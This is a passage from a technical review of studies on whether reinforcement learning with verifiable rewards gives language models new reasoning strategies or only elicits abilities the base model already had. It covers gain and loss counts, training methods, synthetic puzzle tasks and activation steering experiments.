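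| Change from the base model | Problems | With at least 2 correct answers | With at least 5 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained at epoch 2 | 70 of 265 | 27 | 3 |
| Gained at epoch 20 | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost at epoch 20 | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

The losses are clearly real. An unchanged model would show about as many gains as losses at every value of *c*. At epoch 20, there were 32 losses but only 3 gains with at least five correct answers. The gains are much less certain, because most of them are based on a single correct answer.

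The researchers also point out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints out of six, which one lucky attempt could not explain. However, the base model may have failed all 256 attempts at a problem through bad luck. If a problem's success rate stayed at 0.2% throughout, the model would still solve it at two consecutive checkpoints about half the time.

The base model's results can be used to estimate how many gains to expect from chance. Testing the base model a second time amounts to extending its test from 256 attempts to 512. Doubling from 128 to 256 attempts added 3.4 percentage points of coverage on OlympiadBench, 4.3 on Minerva and about 10 on AIME 2025, or about 38 problems in total. If the next doubling added as many, retesting the unchanged base model would also produce about 38 gains. The 70 gains at epoch 2 are well above that number, but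 the 38 at epoch 20 are no more than chance would produce. Some of the gains at epoch 20 may still be real, because by then the model had lost many of its rare solutions and would have had fewer lucky successes.

This estimate is rough, partly because the base model's coverage on OlympiadBench is 71% according to the paper's problem-by-problem counts but 78.5% according to its main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is about 48 problems, roughly as many as the 47 the model gained there at epoch 2.

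Answer format could also account for some early gains. The scoring accepted only boxed answers, so a problem would count as unsolved if the base model found the answer but never boxed it. The researchers attribute part of the improvement from short RLVR runs to better instruction following. A second, independent test of the base model, with people checking unboxed answers, would show how many of the 70 gains remain.

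### Gains and losses in other trained models

Wu and colleagues did the same kind of count for several publicly released models, with far more attempts. For most models, they used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on mathematics problems and 1,024 or 2,048 on science, coding, logic and factual questions. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the model before RLVR did.

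| Model after RLVR | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceeded gains in every case, though the margin was small for some models. All the trained models except OLMo still solved at least 93% of the problems that their starting models had solved.

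The larger number of attempts makes the label "unsolved" more reliable. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the limit is 0.037%. In the mathematics tests, which used 8,192 attempts, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 5 problems and lost 56. ProRL is an important case because its developers trained it for an unusually long time to expand what it could solve.

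Even with these larger budgets, researchers can't be sure which problems are out of reach. When the task was to color a graph with 20 vertices, ProRL solved every puzzle within eight attempts. Its starting model solved 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. On a dice task, ProRL solved every problem within 32 attempts, while the starting model solved about half within 1,024 and all of them within 8,192. A researcher who stopped at 1,024 attempts would have taken many of ProRL's solutions as evidence of new abilities.

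Other gaps persisted at higher numbers of attempts. On the boxnet task, ProRL solved 49% of problems within 16,384 attempts, while its starting model solved 35%. Wu and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have taught ProRL to combine steps that the starting model could perform individually, but only unreliably. They also suggest that it may have taught ProRL to give answers in the required format, although they had corrected many of the starting model's formatting errors before scoring. If the first explanation is right, the gain is hard to classify as old knowledge or a new skill, because the starting model could sometimes perform each step but almost never combined them into a complete solution.

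The team also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench with 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while RLVR gained 25 and lost 61. So not all fine-tuning on this model and dataset loses more problems than it gains. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because example solutions can supply information that a right-or-wrong reward does not.

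### Protecting problems the model rarely solves

If most losses fall on problems that the base model rarely solves, protecting those problems should preserve coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a workshop paper from July 2026, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH. It defines boundary problems as those with a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 40%, which means a success rate of about 0.2% to 10%.

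The paper argues that GRPO neglects such problems by default. If the success rate is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the model gets no direct signal to keep the rare solution. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. By the time the model samples a correct attempt, it may have become even less likely to produce one.

The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, first has the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, training on that problem proceeds as usual. If all fail, the method replaces the reward for that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The table shows results on the Omni-MATH test set, averaged over three training runs.

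| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

In a separate set of 3,000 problems, coverage of boundary problems fell by 39 percentage points under ordinary GRPO and rose by about 2 with anchoring. The model lost 654 boundary problems under ordinary GRPO and 91 with anchoring. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper also reports only 201 lost problems overall under GRPO, fewer than the 654 in the boundary group alone. The benchmark results don't depend on these counts, and anchoring improved coverage in each of the three runs.

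The anchored model's higher coverage shows that a fall in coverage may reflect how researchers allocated training across problems, and may be weak evidence about whether RLVR can teach anything. The higher coverage is not evidence of new learning, because the method tries to preserve solutions that the base model already produces, and neither version of training had much success on problems that the base model almost never solved.

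*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* proposes a method that works as a curriculum by concentrating training on problems the current model seldom solves. Its Bayesian Boundary Gating uses the eight training attempts at each problem to estimate how much a higher success rate on that problem would improve coverage. A problem with no successes gets almost three times the weight of a problem with one, and problems with four or more successes get no weight. The method also gives correct attempts less influence than wrong ones.

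With this curriculum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% on OlympiadBench, whereas standard training lowered it to 68.7%. On Minerva it scored 81.1%, compared with 80.9% for the base model. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems in a single training run. Pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, slightly below the 39.6% reached with GRPO. The curriculum prevented most of the decline in coverage, but there is little evidence that it raised coverage far above the base model's.

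For a problem with no observed success, the curriculum pushes the model away from its wrong attempts, while anchoring holds the model close to the base. According to the overtraining account, the damage comes from training on problems with one or more successes in eight attempts. But when the July study dropped the protected problems and trained only on the rest, pass@256 was 70.5%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. This was a single run with a different model and algorithm, so it is only weak evidence against that account.

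### Whether expansion comes early or late

The June 2026 study found the most gains early in training, after which losses accumulated. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes the opposite order, with RLVR first narrowing what a model can solve and later widening it. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set, so a difference in model or data can't easily explain the disagreement.

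The two-stage account follows from how training changes the score of each possible token. In simplified form, the expected change in the score of token *v* is proportional to

π(*v*) · (*A*(*v*) − average *A*)

where π(*v*) is the token's current probability, *A*(*v*) is its advantage, and the average weights each token by its probability. Because the change is multiplied by π(*v*), a token that the model almost never chooses barely moves, however good it is.

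The researchers illustrate this with a model that has only three choices: a common one with a good reward, a rare one with a better reward and a common one with no reward. At first, the model learns to prefer the good choice to the unrewarded one, and the rare choice's probability hardly changes. Once the good choice dominates, its probability has little room to grow. When the model then samples the rare choice, that choice's reward is above average and the good choice's reward is below average, so probability moves to the rare one.

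The second stage depends on the rare choice earning a higher reward than the common one. In RLVR, every correct answer normally earns the same reward, so a rare correct solution has no advantage over a common one. The researchers say that differences can arise from importance ratios, which correct for how much the model has changed since it generated its attempts. A more natural case would be a rare first step that leads to the right answer 90% of the time, when a common one does so 60% of the time. Training could then shift the model toward the rare step, but the model would already be solving the problem, so pass@256 would hardly change.

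The evidence from real training is mainly entropy curves, which track how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy fell and then rose under an algorithm called GSPO, and when the researchers trained only on attempts with negative advantages. Under standard GRPO, the most widely used algorithm, entropy fell steeply without a similar recovery, so the second stage didn't appear in that run.

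Token entropy is also a poor measure of what a model can solve. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, varied its wording more than Qwen2.5-32B but gave a narrower range of answers. Average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while final-answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

Directly tracking which problems a model solves suggests that losses grow with training. In another run by Wu and colleagues, which applied DAPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gains on OlympiadBench fell from 13 problems at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025, the model solved one more problem than before the run at several intermediate checkpoints, but fewer than before by the end. In the July 2026 study, one GRPO run had the same pass@1 at steps 300 and 1,000, but its coverage of boundary problems had fallen by 16 points at step 300 and by 39 at step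 1,000.

None of these runs lasted more than 1,000 steps, so if the two-stage account is right, they may all have stopped in the first stage. ProRL is a better test because it trained for longer, and it too finished with many more losses than gains. But comparing its start and end can't show whether coverage fell first and then partly recovered. Testing the two-stage account would require counting gains and losses at many checkpoints in a run as long as ProRL's.

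## New strategies on tasks the base model never solves

Base models already solve most mathematics benchmark problems within a few hundred attempts, so it is hard to use these problems to show that training added anything. Some researchers have therefore built tasks on which the base model seems to fail every time. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier claim of this kind from ProRL, which reported progress on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model handled poorly. They point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model arrived at a new method. Their own main experiment used a single family of puzzles.

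### A puzzle in an invented language

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a sequence of colors such as BRRB (blue, red, red, blue). Players drew their factories on a grid, but Sun and colleagues replaced the drawings with a small programming language they invented, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining.

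A program in this language is a list of named nodes that pass the robot from one to the next. A red/blue puller removes a red or blue from the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different node for each color. If the tape is empty or starts with yellow or green, the robot takes a third route. A painter adds one color to the end of the tape. The factory accepts robots that reach the end node and rejects those that run out of valid routes or loop forever.

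The researchers wrote 14 families of puzzles. In the HAS family, the program must accept every tape that contains a particular run of colors (the target), such as BRRR, and reject all others. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. A correct program has to keep track of how much of the target it has just matched and, when the next color doesn't fit, work out how much still matches. If the target is GGRBB and the program has just read two greens, a third green should leave the number of matched colors at two, because the last two colors are still GG.

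### From no successes to a perfect score

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each one. Sun and colleagues first trained it with GRPO, rewarding only programs that passed every test case, and training stalled for lack of successes.

They then gave partial credit by setting the reward to the share of test cases a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. From that point, they went back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every problem in the test set.

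Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for when a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. They saw a similar jump when they trained the 14-billion-parameter model Nemotron-14B on HAS.

The jump could come from training gradually strengthening a rare success rather than from a sudden discovery. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce one correct program about every 13 steps, whereas at 1% it would produce about eight per step. Learning speeds up as successes become more common, so the success rate could jump even if the model discovered nothing at that moment. Comparing the first few correct programs with the later ones would show whether the method changed or only became more frequent.

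### What zero successes can show

The base model failed 12,800 times, with 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the highest success rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^12,800 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300. The limit for any single puzzle is much looser. After 128 failures, the success rate on that puzzle could still be as high as 2.3%.

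The stalled GRPO run suggests that the true average was lower than 0.023%. At that rate, 768 attempts per step would yield a correct program every five or six steps, giving GRPO something to reinforce. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a success would appear only about once every 130 steps, which may be too rare for training to get started. The experiment is therefore consistent with a base model that could solve these puzzles very rarely, but it rules out, with good confidence, one that solved them often enough for ordinary sampling to find the solutions.

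### Whether the parts were already there

Partial credit can guide training only if some failed programs pass more tests than others. The base model must therefore have written some programs that ran, but those programs didn't need to contain the right idea. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where it should reject.

Sun and colleagues print a more informative response from the base model. The response to a prompt about detecting BRRR was a plan to simulate a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, and it listed states for how much of BRRR had been matched. This plan is right, and the trained model used it too, but the two models' programs differ in what they do when a color doesn't fit the pattern.

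| Matched so far | Next color | Base model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Rejects the tape | Keeps looking |
| B | B | Rejects the tape | Treats the new B as the start of a match |
| BR or BRR | B | Rejects the tape | Treats the new B as the start of a match |

The base model's program could accept only tapes that begin with BRRR, but the model wrote that the program would accept BBRRR, so it didn't trace its own program correctly. It also seems to have left out the keyword that declares a puller, and without that keyword the program would not run. Judging by this one example, training taught the model to carry out a plan it already had, and part of the improvement may have come from learning the invented syntax.

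A second experiment also suggests that the skill could grow out of something the base model already did, even though the base model scored zero on HAS. Instead of giving partial credit, the researchers trained the model on basic puzzles, then on a family called REGEX, in which tapes must match a pattern of repeated colors, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty in which the tape stands for a binary number, the model made little progress on HAS. REGEX and HAS both require matching patterns, and the base model already solved a small fraction of REGEX puzzles.

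Partial credit did not help with every family. In PREPEND, the program must put colors such as BR at the front of the tape, but painters can add colors only at the end. One solution is to paint a marker followed by BR, then move the original colors one at a time from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. The partial score rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle. If partial credit works by strengthening parts that the base model already has, the parts needed for PREPEND may have been missing or too rare. The result would be the same if the model had the parts but partial credit rewarded the wrong programs.

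### Transfer to harder and combined problems

The HAS test puzzles closely resembled the training puzzles. To study broader transfer, Sun and colleagues separately trained the same base model on BouncingSim, a task in which the model writes a program to predict the position of an object bouncing inside a polygon. The training scenes came from six families, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, all at the easiest level.

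On new scenes at that level, the trained model's programs passed every test 70–85% of the time. The rate was 50–75% one level up, 15–50% at the next and below 10% on hard scenes. The model also solved 60–70% of scenes that combined two features it had seen only separately, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before training.

The model scored near zero on scenes in which the object follows a perfectly repeating path. Sun and colleagues consider these a different kind of problem because a solver could exploit the repetition. But a general simulation should handle a repeating path like any other, so the failure may mean that the model's programs were less general than its other scores suggest. The test also required accurate positions at evenly spaced times, which may have made it harder.

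No single run had both a starting score of zero and broad transfer, because the base model already solved some of the easiest BouncingSim scenes. The transfer results are good evidence that the model learned a reusable way of writing simulations, but they can't show that it had none of this skill before fine-tuning.

These results also differ from those of *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark by some of the same researchers. There, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of the skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that simulation programs are easier to combine, because a model can merge the code for two features without inventing a new line of reasoning.

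### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain the *OMEGA* result differently. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills only if some training problems require combining them.

They tested this with 25 functions that transform strings, such as removing the vowels or repeating every character. Each had a meaningless name, such as func_16. In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a function and had it work out the output. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it would learn to apply each function from its name alone. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning on problems without definitions, rewarding only correct outputs. They tested the models on functions left out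 of the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs, or on a mix of single functions and pairs, also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. These results support Yuan and colleagues' account of how to train a model to compose functions, at least on this task. But the BouncingSim model learned to combine features without training on any combined problems, so they aren't always necessary.

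Whether composition was new to the model seems to depend on how many functions were composed. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, much as base models do on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. On problems with more functions, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues regard this as clear evidence of a new skill, and argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty can hide such gains.

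But a widening gap can also come from doing the same thing more reliably. Suppose training raises the chance of handling each function correctly from 30% to 70%, and a problem requires every function to be right. With two functions, success per attempt rises from 9% to 49%, and both models solve nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts. With eight functions, it rises from about 0.007% to 5.8%, and the trained model leads by about 6 percentage points with one attempt and more than 90 with 1,024. The same change looks like reweighting on the two-function problems and new learning on the eight-function problems.

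Yuan and colleagues also examined how the models failed by having another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify responses to three-function problems. In more than half of its failures, the starting model ignored the composition, for example by working out only one of the functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, this error disappeared, and 55% of responses had the structure right but made a mistake within a single function. The model had changed how it approached the problems, so greater accuracy on individual functions can't fully explain the improvement.

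However, the starting model may have learned to ignore composition during the first stage, when it trained on about 116,000 examples with one function each. Llama might have been able to trace nested functions well before that, in which case reinforcement learning restored an old ability. The poor results of fine-tuning on pairs are some evidence against this explanation, because Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered deliberately hidden abilities with very few demonstrations. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with their definitions in the prompt would answer the question more directly.

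The learned skill also carried over to Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers first taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on the string problems. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%. When the string training used single functions, accuracy was 20%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The model seems to have learned something about combining steps that wasn't tied to strings, though it could already do some of this before the string training, when it scored 17%.

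Some of the task's functions duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) removes these and reuses the task with 21 functions. In the original set, for example, two functions rotate a string using different code but give the same result, and reversing the order of words does nothing to a string without spaces. Some problems were therefore shallower than their label, and some functions left out of the second stage may have had duplicates in it. These flaws affect all the models on the same test, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

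### Whether composition can start from nothing

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The researchers chained together arithmetic subproblems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five subproblems. The model improved substantially if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two. If that training had included only single subproblems, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve each subproblem.

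The starting success rates may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model solved fairly often when given many attempts. A model that has never chained anything may get no three-part problem right, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. If so, both studies are evidence that reinforcement learning can extend composition to greater depths, but not that it can create composition in a model that had shown none.

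Other experiments fit this reading. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also used the string functions and found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on unseen compositions after supervised training on examples of composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for composition.

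*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary problems by joining them in pairs, where solving the second required the answer to the first. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models trained on single problems already solved many of the chains, so the gains are better evidence of greater reliability than of a new strategy.

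### Mazes that the base model solves less often than chance

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (Shen, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) looked for new abilities in a model that works with images as well as text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to solve pictured mazes by writing a list of moves (up, down, left or right). The training mazes needed at most five moves. As in the Manufactoria experiment, the researchers gave partial credit, here for each correct move before the first mistake.

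On five-move mazes, the base model solved none within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved all of them within 128. Shen and colleagues conclude that valid solutions were effectively absent from the base model. But there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists of five moves, so a program that picked one at random each time would solve about 63% of such mazes within 1,024 attempts. The base model did far worse than chance, so something must have kept it from producing correct answers, perhaps a habit of giving lists of the wrong length or repeating the same few paths. Training may have taught the model to navigate, but breaking such a habit could have accounted for much of the improvement by itself.

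The longer mazes provide a better test, because the model had not trained on them.

| Moves needed | Trained model, one attempt | Random moves, one attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts | Random moves, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 41% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 0.006% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.002% | 0% | 1.6% |

With one attempt, the trained model solved mazes of six and seven moves roughly 20 to 30 times as often as chance, so it had learned something that extended past its training. With 1,024 attempts, when guessing also succeeds fairly often, it did only about twice as well as chance.

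Shen and colleagues also tested the model on real maps. Its routes on trail maps shortened from 2.29 to 1.47 times the length of the best route, but its routes on urban maps hardly changed. On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 7.5% while responses doubled in length. The base model could already solve some of these problems, so the improvement shows useful transfer but doesn't show that the ability was new.

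### Checking the method behind the answer

A model can solve new problems with a poor method, and some researchers have chosen tasks that let them check the method directly. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems with well-known algorithms. In Activity Scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a list. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time and repeatedly takes the next one that fits. Every test problem had exactly one best schedule, and the model reported both the schedule and the number of activities in it.

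The number alone is easy to guess because it cannot exceed 16. With enough attempts, the base model got it right on nearly every problem, slightly more often than the model trained to give the correct number. But the trained model found the exact schedule for 64% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 14% for the base model. The table gives three stricter measures, the first two of which use each model's most common response in 256 attempts.

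| Measure | Base model | Rewarded for the number | Rewarded for the exact schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 24% | 68% | 74% |
| Exact schedule | 0.4% | 34% | 72% |
| Correctly sorted list in the written reasoning | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

Alam and Rastogi also state that the models rewarded for schedules found the exact schedule within 256 attempts on about 60% of problems. That figure can't be right if the most common response was correct on 72%.

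The models often began by writing out what looked like a sorted list, but the list was almost always wrong, even when the schedule was right. They therefore can't have used it to build the schedule the way the standard algorithm would. They might still have used a sound method, such as searching the original list each time for the activity that finishes next. The written reasoning is a poor guide to how the models got their answers, and the check doesn't identify what they did instead.

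Sorting is one part of the algorithm for the scheduling problem. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer, so its accuracy on the problem fell to almost zero.

In the second problem, the model had to find the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest series of rising values that can be picked from a list without changing its order. The model rewarded for the correct length soon stopped writing out its reasoning. It gave the right length more consistently than the base model but remained poor at identifying the subsequence, which suggests it had learned to estimate the length.

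To test for such shortcuts, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's answers from features of the list, such as its range and its longest run of rising values. The features explained 74–87% of the variation in the trained models' answers and none in the base model's. They take this as evidence of heuristics, but the features also included results from patience sorting, an algorithm that yields the correct length. A model that solved every problem properly would have given answers that were just as predictable, so the analysis shows only that the answers had become systematic.

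Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, could observe the model's method more directly on Countdown, where each solution is an arithmetic expression with a visible structure. The expression (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) splits the work into two equal parts, while 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)) nests each step inside the right-hand side of the one before. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on and used structures it had not seen in training. It learned balanced structures first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, even at the same depth. A pass@k score would not show this difference. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also uses synthetic tasks to make a model's strategy visible, and it probes the model's hidden states as well.

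### What makes a strategy new

These studies disagree partly because they define "new strategy" differently. Sun and colleagues ask whether training instilled a procedure that the model could not previously carry out. By that standard, the HAS result is a strong case of new learning. But the base model could already describe the plan, so someone who considers the plan itself to be the strategy would call the same result elicitation.

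Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. Evidence that the base model already had those abilities therefore doesn't count against a new skill, but evidence that it could already combine them does. Their starting model sometimes composed two functions, so the gains on pairs look like elicitation, and the case for a new skill depends on problems that compose more than two. Abdulsalam and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, describe an intermediate position, in which the base model provides weak procedural ingredients and reinforcement learning builds them into reliable higher-level strategies.

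Alam and Rastogi's standard is stricter in another way, since it requires the answer to come from a sound procedure. A model that found a shortcut the base model never used could pass a zero-coverage test and still fail theirs. The shortcut would be new, but it would not be the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

For HAS, researchers could narrow the disagreement by helping the base model in stages, first with several worked programs for other puzzles in the invented language, then with the correct table of states for the puzzle being tested. If the worked programs were enough for the model to solve the puzzle, the main obstacle was the syntax. If the model also needed the table, it had lacked the rule for stepping back after a mismatch, and that rule would be the best candidate for what training added.

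## Internal features found before training but used only after it

In the HAS experiment, the base model could describe a plan that it could not carry out. Similarly, a pattern in a model's activations can exist before fine-tuning but affect what the model writes only afterward. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) reports such a case in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from the Llama model by distillation. The paper examines backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

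### Extracting a direction and adding it back

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A consistent difference between two groups of these lists defines a direction in activation space.

To find a direction for backtracking, Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model respond to 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences where it backtracked. They recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences, and computed

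*v* = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation over all sampled positions

Measuring before the event makes it more likely that *v* captures something that leads to backtracking, rather than the word "Wait" itself. To test the direction, they added it to the activations while a model was writing:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength. This is called steering. Unlike a linear probe, steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output.

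The researchers computed *v* twice from the same reasoning texts, once with the reasoning model's activations and once with the base model's. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But two closely related models would probably represent many features of the same text similarly, so the similarity alone is weak evidence about backtracking.

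The steering results are more informative. Either version of *v* made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's version worked about as well as the other. Neither version had this effect on the base model. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but *v* had a clearly larger effect. The base model's version of *v* did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" as next words, so it was not just a trigger for those words.

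Counting words is a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified about 63% of the sentences the count flagged as real backtracking when the model was not steered, and about 48% when it was strongly steered. The researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83%. The count would also miss backtracking if a base model reconsidered its answer in other words.

### Why presence and use give different verdicts

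These results suggest elicitation if having the representation counts as having the ability. If the model must also be able to act on the representation, the base model lacked the ability, and training added it by linking the representation to backtracking. Ward and colleagues take the intermediate view that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation as an input to a new mechanism.

It isn't clear what the base model was representing. It produced its version of *v* while reading text the reasoning model had written, so the direction may reflect something about that text, such as uncertainty or a stalled argument. When the researchers used the direction as a probe, it was active in many places without backtracking, and some backtracking occurred without it. They suspect it is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. The base model therefore had something related to backtracking,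 but this doesn't show that it had a hidden ability to backtrack.

The base model's failure is also limited evidence, because Ward and colleagues steered it with only this kind of direction. A prompt with worked examples of backtracking might have succeeded. If so, the base model might have had the ability all along under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition.

### Steering a base model toward reasoning

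Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether steering could make base models solve more problems. They used four reasoning models that the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project trained by reinforcement learning, four distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation using a few learned features, to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as calculating or breaking down a problem. They then trained one steering vector per category to push the base model toward the token the reasoning model had written.

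In the test, both models process the same text as the answer grows. If they agree on the next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token. The result is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

(steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

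The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, for six of the nine pairs.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
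| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap on three mathematics benchmarks for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its detailed results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

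Ward and colleagues studied the pair in the last row. They emphasized that fine-tuning reused what the base model had, whereas Venhoff and colleagues would count the same fine-tuning as teaching something new. The measurements don't conflict. The base model had a representation related to backtracking, but steering didn't make it reason like the distilled model in either study.

### What the steering supplies

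The steered base model gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which processes every token and whose activations determine where to steer and toward which kind of step. The vectors and the small network that sets their strength were also trained on the reasoning model's text.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering can't simply supply answers, because it affects only about 5–12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs. But even that share could carry an answer. A solution with 60 steered tokens and 15 categories allows 15⁶⁰ sequences of instructions, far more than are needed to specify a number. The system probably doesn't encode answers this way, but it could help the base model avoid mistakes. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the disagreement between the paired models shows where the error is, and steering away from the base model's first choice may be enough to correct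 it.

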